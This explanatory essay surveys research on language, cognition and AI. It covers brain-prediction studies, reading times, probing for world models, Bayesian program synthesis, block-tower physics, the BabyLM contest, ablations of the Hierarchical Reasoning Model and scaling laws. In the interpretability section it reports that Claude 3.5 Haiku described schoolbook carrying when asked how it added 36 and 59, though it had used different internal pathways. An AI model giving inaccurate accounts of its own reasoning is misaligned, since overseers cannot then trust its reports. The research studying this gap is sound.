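The same idea may explain why predicting text teaches a network so much. The word "mortgage" summarises an arrangement between a lender, a borrower and a house. Texts that use it describe interest rates, missed payments and evictions in many different ways. A network can predict new texts more accurately, and with less of its capacity, by representing how the arrangement works than by memorising every text. Lupyan and colleagues argue that, by doing this, a strong enough learner will recover a compressed model of the world as people understand it. People have already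 discovered the categories, so the learner doesn't have to.

Lupyan and colleagues also respond to the brain scans, arguing that processing grammar is a specialised skill that may come to occupy its own areas of the brain with practice, even if language helped to shape the thinking that happens elsewhere. Similarly, the circuits an LLM uses to make a verb agree with its noun are probably quite different from those it uses to diagnose an illness, but its medical ability is not independent of language, since it acquired that ability from text. They therefore reject a sharp division in LLMs between formal linguistic competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) and functional competence (using language to reason and act).

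Experiments on people support a moderate version of the view that thought depends on language. People learn a new category more easily if it has a name, even when they see the same examples. They get worse at learning rules when another task occupies their capacity for language. Deaf children without a conventional sign language struggle to work out what other people believe, while adults who lose language to a stroke mostly keep that ability. People may therefore need language to develop the ability, but not to continue using it.

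Fedorenko and colleagues would dispute some of this. They note that a symbol such as "9" can do the job of a number word, and that the language network doesn't respond to mathematics. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, disagrees with them and claims that language creates thoughts, though he argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory rather than new experiments. Most of this dispute doesn't matter for building machines, because an LLM can learn from the knowledge that language carries from one generation to the next, whether or not people think in words. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves think that human success would have been unlikely without that knowledge.

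It is still uncertain whether language itself plays a special role in intelligence or is just where people happened to store what they know. Lupyan and colleagues propose comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, and they predict that the second kind would do poorly at analogies and at reasoning about other people's minds. Nobody has made that comparison at anything like the scale of a modern LLM. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, calls recent AI development one of the most expensive and ambitious scientific experiments in history, but it still lacks a control group for testing what language contributes to intelligence.

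### Predicting brains and readers

Researchers also use LLMs to study people. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models could predict brain activity. They gave each model the sentences that people had read in a scanner and recorded the model's internal activity. They used some of the sentences to fit a simple formula that predicted brain activity from the model's activity, then tested the formula on the rest. For one set of recordings, the best model, GPT-2 XL, predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the measurements. It did much less well on recordings of people listening to stories.

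Even the good result was partly an artefact of the test, because many of the sentences came from the same short passages, and brain activity recorded at nearby moments is similar whatever the person is reading. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed that a trivial predictor based only on how close together the sentences had been could beat the language models on tests of this kind. On a fairer test, the length and position of a sentence and the meanings of its individual words accounted for most of what the models predicted, and only a small part depended on how the models combined words.

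A more convincing experiment used a model to change brain activity instead of just fitting the model to recorded activity. Greta Tuckute and colleagues scanned five people as they read 1,000 sentences and used the results to build a predictor based on GPT-2 XL. They then searched with it for new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses in the language network. The sentences worked as intended in new participants. This shows that a model can be used to control activity in part of the human brain, but the result doesn't reveal what procedure the brain follows.

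Reading times show the difference between predicting text and modelling a reader. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word w is by its surprisal,

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | the words before it),

where P is the probability that a language model gives the word in that context. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. In 2013 Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy found that the time people spend on a word rises in a straight line with its surprisal, over a very wide range of probabilities.

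Up to a point, language models that predict words better also give better estimates of human reading times, as one would expect if people read by predicting words. But in 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that larger models fitted reading times worse than smaller ones, and that the fit was best after training on about two billion tokens, a tiny amount by current standards. The largest models encode so many names and rare facts that they easily predict words that slow a person down.

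Language models also underestimate some reading difficulties. Readers of "The horse raced past the barn fell" usually have to stop at "fell" and work out that somebody raced the horse past the barn. Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues measured how 2,000 people read several kinds of misleading sentence. Language models predicted some slowing at the critical word, but far less than the readers showed. Readers seem to do more at that point than register an unlikely word, perhaps rebuilding the structure of the sentence. A model can therefore become much better at language while becoming a worse account of how people process it.

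### What language models mean for linguistics

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not, although presumably neither had ever occurred in English. He concluded that no statistical model could distinguish them, and many linguists came to believe that only a system of formal rules could describe a grammar.

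Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, agree that probability and grammar are different things. GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, but gives the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" only about 2⁻⁵⁵ because the words in it are rarer. A fair test has to hold such factors constant, so researchers give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is." A model that used only neighbouring words would tend to choose "is," because the nearest noun is "cabinet." GPT-2 gives the correct verb a higher probability in nearly all sentences of this type. People produce the correct form about 85% of the time.

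Some critics of using LLMs in linguistics say that the models haven't learned the central properties of human language. This objection has some merit, because models sometimes succeed by using shortcuts, and a program that counts short word sequences does fairly well on parts of one popular grammar test. Researchers can check for shortcuts by controlling what a model sees in training and then testing it on sentences unlike any of those. Other critics say that the models are too different from people to be informative. *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) estimates that an LLM trains on about ten trillion words, while a person encounters about a hundred million. A model trained on that much text cannot show that a child could learn grammar from a child's experience, but it can refute the claim that no statistical learner could acquire grammar.

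The subtlest objection is that a neural network can learn to approximate almost anything. Ptolemy's astronomy could reproduce any planet's movement by adding circles on circles, so its success revealed little about why planets move as they do. Similarly, networks' success with English would reveal little about language if they could learn every conceivable language equally easily, which experiments can test.

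At the other extreme, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi has argued that LLMs refute Chomsky's whole approach to language. Futrell and Mahowald reject this too. They see LLMs as working examples of how a system can learn grammar gradually from use, but not as a complete theory of language, which they say nobody has. Without linguistics, researchers wouldn't have known to test "The keys to the cabinet," and they couldn't explain why languages have the structures that LLMs learn. That seems the most sensible position, though accepting it means conceding a good deal to the scaling route, since engineers built LLMs largely without the theories that linguists now use to examine them.

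### World models inside networks

If predicting text can teach a network about the world, researchers should be able to find traces of what it has learned. This is easier to test with games, because researchers know exactly what the network should represent. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network of the same general design as an LLM on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board and turn over their opponent's. They gave the network only lists of moves, without the rules or any view of a board, but after training only about one in 10,000 of its predicted moves was illegal.

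To find out how it did this, Li and colleagues trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to identify what was on each square from the first network's internal activity. The best probes misidentified fewer than 2% of squares. A probe can find information that a network contains but doesn't use, so they also altered the activity to represent a board on which one disc had changed colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network stores the board in a simple form, recording whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

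Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York, and the networks learned to give valid directions almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by one network's answers, they found streets that don't exist, some running at impossible angles or passing over other streets. When they closed 1% of the streets, so that the network had to find detours, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. A network trained on random routes learned a better map than those trained on efficient ones, presumably because its training data covered more of the city.

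In a related 2025 experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of simulated planets. It did so accurately, but without finding the principle behind them. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a law that looked nothing like Newton's and changed from one sample to another.

LeCun's claim that LLMs lack world models is therefore too simple, and so is the claim that good predictions prove they have them. The Othello network used an internal representation of the board, while the taxi network performed well with an inaccurate map until the roads changed. Both networks were small, and each was trained on one narrow kind of data, so neither result carries over directly to an LLM. But they show that researchers have to test what a network has learned under conditions that differ from its training.

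### What models compute and what they can report

Researchers at Anthropic have traced some of the steps inside a full-sized LLM, the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 2025 they gave it a sentence to complete about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found activity representing Texas, which led to "Austin." When they replaced this with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento," which showed that it was combining two facts rather than repeating a memorised sentence.

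The same group examined how the model added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The model had learned to do arithmetic separately from learning to explain it, so its explanation did not accurately describe its own procedure.

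Models do seem able to describe some of their internal states. In another Anthropic study from 2025, Jack Lindsey identified the pattern of activity that corresponded to a concept, such as text written in capitals, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an added concept and named it correctly about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when he had added nothing. The model sometimes named the concept before the concept had affected any text it could read back, which suggests that it has some genuine, though unreliable, access to its internal activity.

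Other researchers have trained LLMs to answer questions in ordinary English about a network's internal activity. If the answers became reliable, researchers could explain an LLM far faster, without tracing every circuit by hand. But a fluent answer can be wrong, as the explanation based on the school method of addition was, so researchers still need to check answers with experiments like the one with Texas and California.

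### Whether understanding can follow building

Engineers built useful steam engines for about a century before Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 what limits their efficiency. The science that followed helped people build much better engines. Ganguli hopes for something similar in AI. He proposes a single science of intelligence that would cover both brains and artificial networks and draw on physics, neuroscience and AI.

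Physics has already explained why neural networks rarely get stuck at a high error during training. A network learns by changing its weights to reduce its error, much as a ball rolls downhill, and researchers used to worry that it would settle in a shallow hollow far above the lowest point. Ganguli points out that the ground at the bottom of a hollow has to rise in every direction. A network with a billion weights can move in a billion directions, and unless its error is already low, at least one of them almost certainly leads down.

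Neuroscience could help to close the gaps between machines and brains. A brain learns from far fewer words than an LLM and runs on about 20 watts, while training an LLM can take tens of megawatts, about a million times as much. The gap in total energy is smaller, because training takes months and a person learns for years. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, while a 20-megawatt training run that lasts three months uses about 43,000, roughly ten thousand times as much. The trained model can also be copied without repeating the training, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. Ganguli thinks that studying how children choose what to learn, how adults teach them and how neurons compute with slow, unreliable parts could help to narrow the gap.

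He takes his standard of understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman, who thought people understand a physical system if they can say something about how it will behave without solving its equations. Engineers can say roughly how water will flow round a rock without simulating it. To understand an LLM this way, researchers would need a series of descriptions, each leaving out more detail than the last, and would have to know which details matter for which behaviour. They are a long way from that. The Anthropic group said its methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

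Ganguli writes that human understanding may be immensely helpful but is "not strictly necessary" if the aim is a working product, because people only have to check that the proof is correct or the drug works. This is reasonable for tasks with a clear test, but less reassuring for a system so capable that nobody can check everything it does. A mature science of intelligence might also come too late to affect which route reaches superintelligence first, unless AI systems that do research speed it up.

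A science of trained networks might not be a science of the human mind. A complete explanation of how an LLM adds 36 and 59 would not explain how a child does it. But a superintelligence doesn't have to think like a person, so a theory of trained networks could be just as useful to engineers as a theory of the mind. Scientific understanding might then be enough to build a superintelligence, even if scientists first gained that understanding by studying machines.

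### Progress at Marr's three levels

The science of language has made the most progress at Marr's computational level, which describes what problem a system solves and why. Linguists can now explain some features of grammar as solutions to the problem of communicating efficiently. Related words are easier to process when they are close together, and a study of 37 languages found that they are closer than expected by chance in all of them. Fedorenko and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas." The distances between related words add up to 13 in English order and 15 in Japanese order, which puts verbs and prepositions after their nouns. The total would be 22 in a language that put verbs after their objects but prepositions before their nouns, and few languages combine the two. Ambiguity has a similar explanation. Listeners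 can usually work out the meaning from context, so a language can reuse short, easy words instead of having a separate long one for everything.

Scientists have no comparable account of thought in general. Probabilistic models explain many human judgments in areas that researchers have studied carefully, but nobody can state precisely what makes a fact relevant in a new situation. McShane's program failed on this problem when the grandmother turned out to be a lawyer.

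At the algorithmic level, scientists can predict much more than they can explain. Surprisal predicts how long people will look at most words, and GPT-2 XL can predict which sentences will excite the language network, but neither describes the procedure a reader follows. Fedorenko and colleagues list basic questions that remain open, including whether thought uses symbols, the distributed patterns found in neural networks, or both, and how the language network forms between the ages of about six months and three years, when children start linking words to meanings. Researchers know little about how it forms because children that young are very hard to scan precisely.

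Scientists understand the implementation level well only for small or simple systems. Ganguli describes a computer model of the retina that predicts its responses to natural scenes and reproduces the results of two decades of experiments. The model goes well beyond the filter that Marr proposed. In 2024 scientists published a map of the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain and the connections between them. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. Researchers know which regions become active when someone reads "The dog that bit the postman ran away," but not how the cells there retain "the dog" until the reader reaches "ran away."

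Even a wiring diagram of the brain wouldn't be enough. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986, yet they still can't predict everything the worm will do. LLMs are stronger evidence. Their developers can read every weight, repeat any computation exactly and write down the training objective in one line, so they know far more about the hardware and the goal than any neuroscientist knows about a brain's. They still don't know most of the algorithms the weights implement, and an engineer would need to know such algorithms to build a mind from an explanation.

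## Experiments that compare built-in structure with learning from data

Researchers can test whether partial theories of the mind's algorithms are useful by building a theory into one system, leaving it out of another, and giving both the same problems. Such experiments have covered reasoning about sport and falling blocks, methods modelled on how children learn language, and a network with a design based on the brain.

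### Bayesian models of cognition

Bayesian models treat thinking as reasoning with probabilities. A person starts with some idea of how likely each possibility is, which statisticians call the prior, and revises it as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule states how far to revise it:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d),

where h is a hypothesis, d is the evidence, P(h) is the prior, P(d | h) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(d) is how probable the evidence is overall.

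Suppose athletes have a strength of 1, 2 or 3, all equally common, and an athlete of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). Athlete A beats athlete B, and nobody knows anything else about them. If A's strength is 3, A's chance of winning is 3/4, 3/5 or 1/2, depending on B's strength, and the average of these is 61.7%. The average is 52.2% if A's strength is 2 and 36.1% if it is 1. A's overall chance of winning is the average of these three figures, 50%. By Bayes' rule, the win raises the chance that A has strength 3 from 33.3% to 0.617 × 0.333 / 0.5, or 41.1%.

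Now suppose A had an energy drink that doubled A's strength for that match. Even a weak athlete would then have won more often than not, so the win is weaker evidence that A is strong, and the chance that A has strength 3 is only 38.7%. The calculation accounts for the drink without a separate rule about energy drinks. It also lowers the chance that B has strength 3 from 33.3% before the loss to 25.6% after it, or to 27.9% if A had the drink. Researchers call a set of answers coherent when they fit together like this.

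A probabilistic program can get the same results by simulation. It picks the two strengths at random, simulates the match, and discards every run in which A loses. In 1,000 runs A should win about 500 times, and A's strength should be 3 in about 206 of those. The program can also include injuries, weather or anything else that somebody can simulate, but it becomes slow when the evidence is unusual, because it has to discard nearly every run.

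Bayes' rule also gives a way to measure the value of built-in knowledge. Suppose one learner initially gives the truth a 90% chance and another gives it 1%. If each observation doubles the odds in favour of the truth, the second learner needs ten extra observations to catch up. Those ten matter a lot to a child who gets a dozen examples, but very little to a network that gets a billion. With a richer set of hypotheses, the gap could be far larger. But if a learner gives the truth no chance at all, no amount of evidence can correct it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Built-in structure is therefore most useful when data are scarce, and wrong structure can do permanent harm. This fits Sutton's observation that adding human knowledge helps at first and then holds a system back.

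### How a description becomes a program

Tenenbaum describes an alternative to writing these programs by hand, called rational meaning construction. An LLM translates sentences into a probabilistic program, which then does the reasoning. In one test, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall to the floor if someone bumped the table. The LLM turned each description into code for a simulated scene. The results, averaged over a few translations and simulations, predicted people's judgments almost as well as an earlier simulation had predicted judgments about pictures.

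In that test, the researchers had already determined what mattered, namely the positions of the blocks and the laws of physics. The model synthesis architecture also has to work out what matters. The method works only if the small model M that it builds for a problem gives nearly the same answer as reasoning from everything a person knows:

P(answer | problem, all knowledge) ≈ P(answer | M).

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built a version from Llama 3.1 70B, an LLM that Meta released in 2024, and a programming language called WebPPL. In one of their examples, Kay beats Avery at tug-of-war but pulls a shoulder muscle, which limits how hard Kay can pull from then on. The system handles this in the following steps:

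1. The LLM translates every observation and question into a line of code. The code now mentions a pulled muscle, but nothing in it defines what a pulled muscle does.
2. The LLM writes down relevant background knowledge in ordinary English, such as that these injuries are rare, that they affect later matches, and that stronger athletes probably try harder.
3. It lists which factors depend on which. Kay's pull in a given match depends on strength, effort and any earlier injury.
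4. It produces eight versions of the background and the list, and scores them. The system keeps the version with the highest score.
5. The LLM turns that version into a complete program. In the program that Wong and colleagues print, an athlete has a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match and then pulls with 70% of their normal strength.
6. WebPPL simulates the tournament again and again until it has 500 or 1,000 simulations that agree with the description, then calculates the answers from those.

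Anyone who can read code can see which assumptions led to an answer, and can change the 70% to 50% and see how the answer changes. But the 70% and the 5% are the LLM's guesses, and the LLM also scores its own suggestions, so the system still depends on a network that nobody fully understands.

### Testing the architecture against people

Wong and colleagues compared the system with people on invented tournaments in tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Participants read the results of a few matches, then answered eight questions about how strong certain athletes were, how hard they had tried (or how well they had shot) in a particular match, and who would win a new one. For each question, they marked five answers on a scale to show how unsure they were.

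In the first experiment, 78 people read a full explanation of how strength and effort affected the results. In the second, 80 people got only a brief description and had to fill in the rest from general knowledge. In the third, 20 people acted as sports commentators and made up new facts that would change a prediction, for example that an athlete had barely slept. Another 20 people then judged nine tournaments with one of these comments added to each. The researchers gave the same problems to the architecture and to Llama alone. Llama either answered directly or wrote out its reasoning first.

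The architecture's average answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. Overall, it came closer to people than Llama alone did, with or without written reasoning. The difference was largest in the third experiment, where the comments introduced something new. On biathlon, Llama alone did about as well as the architecture.

Llama's typical mistake was to give too much weight to an upset. When an athlete who usually won lost a single race, the model sometimes inferred that the athlete was weak and predicted another loss in the next race. A program that separates lasting strength from the effort in one race can attribute the loss to low effort that day. This is good evidence that explicit structure can make an LLM's reasoning more coherent, at least for models of that generation. Wong and colleagues point out that newer models trained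 to reason would probably do better alone but would probably also write better programs, so it is unclear whether the gap would grow or shrink.

Several design choices also made the test less open-ended. The researchers selected nine of the commentators' 81 comments, leaving out any longer than a sentence and choosing comments about a single athlete over general remarks, such as that it was raining. All three sports had the same underlying structure, with one factor that stayed fixed and one that varied between matches. The LLM's instructions included complete example programs for the other sports, so it could adapt a good deal of existing code.

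The most revealing failure was that the system couldn't make proper sense of comments such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers gave it code for putting events in order. It could then model what happened before and after an injury. A mind that builds its own models would have to invent such concepts itself, but scientists still supply some of them.

### Will the tower fall?

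The experiments with sports mainly measure how closely a system's answers match people's, because questions about an imaginary athlete's strength have no correct answer apart from what a model implies. Experiments with block towers can also measure accuracy, since a tower either falls or stands.

In 2013 Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Tenenbaum showed people pictures of towers of ten blocks and asked how likely each was to fall. They compared the answers with those of a program that hadn't been trained on towers but used a simulation like the physics engines in video games. As *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020) explains, the main difference from a game is that the simulation is rough and partly random, because a person looking at a tower can't tell exactly where every block is. The program ran the simulation repeatedly with slightly different block positions, and its estimate was the share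 of runs in which the tower fell. These estimates had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average judgments, where 1 would be a perfect match.

In *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016) compared a simulation of this kind with networks that learned from examples. They generated images of four-block towers, half of them stable, and trained convolutional networks on up to 200,000 of these images, each labelled as stable or unstable. The networks included LeNet, which is small, and AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They trained AlexNet both with and without earlier training on photographs. They then tested the simulation and the networks on new four-block towers and on towers of three and five blocks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

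| | Stable, four blocks | Unstable, four blocks | All, four blocks | Three blocks | Five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.0 | 92.9 | 65.5 | 76.5 | 59.0 |
| Physics simulation | 40.7 | 99.0 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| LeNet, 200,000 images | 91.3 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 50.5 | 64.0 |
| AlexNet with earlier training, 200,000 images | 94.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 | 51.0 | 78.5 |
| AlexNet with earlier training, 1,000 images | 72.5 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 55.0 | 72.0 |

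People did badly on stable towers because a carefully balanced tower looks as if it is about to fall. The simulation made the same mistake because a small error in where it places a block will often topple a balanced tower but rarely stabilize an unbalanced one. The networks didn't show this bias and were much more accurate than people at the task they had been trained on.

With three blocks, however, the heavily trained networks did no better than chance, although people find shorter towers easier. The networks had apparently learned something about pictures of four-block towers rather than the general principle of balance. The narrow training may partly explain this. A network that Facebook researchers had trained on towers of two and four blocks had some success with towers of three. Zhang and colleagues accept that more varied training might have produced more human-like behaviour.

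The 70.3% in the table understates what the simulation could do, because the researchers deliberately added errors until its judgments resembled people's. With exact positions and no random pushes, it got 94.2% right, about the same as the best network, without any training on towers. This shows how a theory of human cognition could lead past the human level, since anyone who knows which part of the model represents a human limitation can remove it. But much of the simulation's accuracy comes from Newton's mechanics, which physicists worked out and programmers wrote into the engine. Psychologists found that people seem to run something like a rough simulation. A machine built on that idea also needs the laws to put in the simulation, and there is nothing like Newton's mechanics for most of what people think about.

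*The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) describes interaction networks, a compromise between built-in structure and learning that Battaglia and colleagues introduced in 2016. The designers build in the idea that a scene consists of objects and relations between them, and the network learns from examples how the objects affect one another. It can then make predictions for new arrangements of objects and relations. This seems better than either writing all the physics by hand or learning everything from pixels. People also see the world as objects and relations, but that fact is so general that it is hardly a theory of cognition.

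### Language models and the block towers

Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, gave the tower problem to five LLMs that accept images, using 100 photographs of real towers of two to four wooden blocks. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4V, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and three small models, Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2. People judged 65.6% of the towers correctly. GPT-4V did slightly better than chance, Claude 3 Opus's result was marginal and could have been luck, and the small models did no better than guessing. Nearly all the models could name the colour of the background, so they weren't simply failing to process the pictures.

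GPT-4V also matched people poorly. Its answers accounted for about 7% of the variation in individual people's judgments, compared with 35% for the participants' average judgment. Its results on other tasks were mixed. It came fairly close to human accuracy when asked how many blocks would fall if someone removed one from a pile. But it gave the maximum rating of 100 every time it was asked how far it agreed that a ball would have gone through a gate if another ball hadn't been there.

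All five models date from 2023 or early 2024. In a 2025 follow-up, Schulze Buschoff, Tenenbaum and others trained a newer open model on similar problems. It improved on the type of problem it was trained on, but the improvement didn't carry over reliably to pictures that looked different or to other kinds of reasoning. Neither experiment included the leading models of 2026. Tenenbaum writes that AI systems have yet to match the simulation's agreement with people on these towers, but the results he cites can't show whether that is still true. Poor agreement with people also wouldn't necessarily mean that a model is bad at physics, since the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained differed most from people on the balanced towers, where the networks were right and people were wrong.

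### Learning from as many words as a child hears

Language allows a more direct comparison between human and machine learning. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues write in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that a child can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while LLMs typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. On Ganguli's figures, the ratio is now about 100,000. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training data, or 10 million in a harder version. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes two purposes, which are to help engineers train models on less data and to give scientists models that learn in conditions close enough to a child's that experiments on them might apply to people.

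The organisers test each model's grammar with pairs of sentences, much as researchers tested GPT-2 on "The keys to the cabinet." Other tests cover reading comprehension, general knowledge and keeping track of objects as they are moved around in a text. In 2023 ELC-BERT, a network that learned how much each of its layers should draw on every earlier layer, won both text-only versions of the contest. It outscored models trained on trillions of words on the contest's tests, though the tests cover only a small part of what those models can do.

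ELC-BERT learned by predicting hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, came from the same designers and combined this exercise with ordinary next-word prediction. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word version was AMLM, which also predicts hidden words but changes which words are hidden as training proceeds. In 2026, 18 teams entered a Chinese version of the contest. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that networks that process the whole text at once, instead of word by word, won all three parts, although a word-by-word model came third overall.

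The most successful ways to learn from a child's supply of words train a model to fill gaps in sentences using the words on both sides, which is not how children learn to speak. Many entrants tried to imitate children more closely, with disappointing results. In 2023 a popular method was to start with simple sentences and move on to harder ones, but this usually helped little or not at all. Others added pictures, since children see what people are talking about, or let the model learn by interacting with a larger one. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry with pictures beat the organisers' baseline models and no interactive entry beat the best text-only entries. The organisers have since merged these categories into the main contest.

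*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a small model trained on dialogue and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded better replies. On a grammar test where guessing would score 50%, the best version scored 56.4%, against 72.2% for the baseline. Another version, trained with a different reward, scored 36% at keeping track of objects, against 28% for the baseline. Training on dialogue may teach something useful, but it was a poor way to learn grammar.

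The most encouraging result came from *Once Upon a Time* (2025), in which a small model wrote stories and a larger LLM graded them. One million words of this practice improved the small model's stories as much as 410 million words of ordinary text prediction. Feedback from a capable model can evidently greatly reduce the amount of text a small model needs. But the larger model was a version of Llama trained on trillions of words, so the small model benefited indirectly from all that text. Children likewise benefit from what their parents learned from other people.

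These failures are weak evidence against learning from child development, because the methods were crude. Sorting sentences by difficulty captures very little of what a parent does when talking to a toddler, and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling a cup. The entries also came from small teams, usually with modest budgets. Despite the limit on words, the organisers of the 2024 contest found that entries which used more computation tended to score higher. The only limit the rules now place on computation is that models may read their text at most ten times. Still, after several years, nobody has used the contest to show that knowledge of how children learn makes a better learner.

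How people's data efficiency compares with a machine's also depends on what one counts. A child who has heard 100 million words has also spent years looking, touching and trying things, with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the networks needed about 1,000 labelled pictures to match people who had no training on the task, but those people had been watching things fall since infancy. A trained LLM can likewise pick up a new task from a few examples. People do learn from less data, but their advantage is much smaller over a machine that already knows a lot than over one that starts from nothing.

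### Taking a brain-inspired network apart

In June 2025, Sapient, an AI company in Singapore, announced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network based on how the brain processes information at different speeds. One module plans slowly and another works out details quickly. The network has 27 million adjustable weights, far fewer than the billions in an LLM. Sapient tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. It reported a score of 41%, which seemed a striking success for neuroscience.

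ARC Prize, which runs the puzzles, tested the network in August 2025. The network scored 32% on a hidden set of puzzles, which was still impressive for its size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* then describes experiments in which researchers removed or changed one part of the network at a time and compared it with a transformer, the standard design behind LLMs.

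| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the slow and fast modules with a transformer of the same size | At most about 5 percentage points lower |
| Let the network revise its answer once instead of never | 13 points higher |
| Let it make eight attempts at an answer instead of one | About twice as high |
| Drop the 560 additional training puzzles and use only the examples from the test puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |
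| Make 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no change |

The slow and fast modules, which Sapient had taken from neuroscience, made little difference, and even the remaining gap of five points may be partly due to their extra computation. The most important part was a loop in which the network takes its own answer back as input and improves it. This loop was especially valuable during training. A network trained with many revisions scored over 15 points higher than one trained without them, even when both had only one attempt at the test.

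Engineers didn't need the theory of slow and fast processing to find this feedback loop, because an earlier AI design, the Universal Transformer, already had a similar one. A defender of the brain-inspired design could still point out that brains are full of feedback loops too.

ARC Prize also found that the network, unlike a person, doesn't infer a puzzle's rule from examples when it is given the puzzle. It receives one grid and a code that identifies the puzzle. It must have learned what the code stands for during training, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code wasn't in its training data. This explains why the network kept so much of its score when the researchers removed the other training puzzles.

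Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau later replaced the two modules with a single network about a quarter of the size. ARC Prize reports that her Tiny Recursive Model scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It beat Sapient's network on both, though much larger LLMs have since scored far higher. Her model also depended on the identifying codes. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that it got nothing right when researchers replaced the correct code with a blank or random one. Combining its answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle by vote added nearly 11 percentage points.

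Voting and repeated attempts also help Sapient's network. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) describes how researchers raised its score on very hard sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%. They varied the training data and gave the network more guesses, without adding any more ideas from neuroscience.

Another system that ARC Prize honoured in 2025 makes a better case for theory. Isaac Liao and colleagues' CompressARC trains a new network from scratch on each puzzle, with no other data. It relies on the principle that the best explanation is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the evidence. If L(h) is the length in bits of an explanation h, and L(d | h) is the number of bits still needed to specify the evidence d once h is known, the aim is to minimise

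L(h) + L(d | h).

This is equivalent to using Bayes' rule with a prior of 2^(−L(h)), so each extra bit in an explanation's length halves its prior probability. CompressARC solved between 20% and 34% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, depending on the set. It did so with almost no data because its designers built in a general theory of what makes an explanation good, along with some facts about the puzzles, such as that rotating a grid or changing its colours usually doesn't change the rule. The theory is a scientific understanding of learning, but it comes more from mathematics than from the study of language or the brain.

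## What measurements of scaled-up systems show

Most experiments that compared built-in structure with learning used small systems, and a result for a network with a few million weights may not hold for one with a trillion. Measurements of the largest systems show how far engineers have got without first explaining language and cognition.

### A formula for diminishing returns

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a network's errors shrink as its developers add parameters (adjustable weights), training data or computation. Researchers find it by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results, so it describes a pattern without explaining it. The best-known example comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used more than 400 language models to fit the formula

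L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts text. It is the average surprisal (unexpectedness) of the tokens in a text, calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly how a text will continue. A and α determine how much loss comes from the network's limited size and how fast that part falls as N grows. B and β do the same for the limited amount of training text as D grows.

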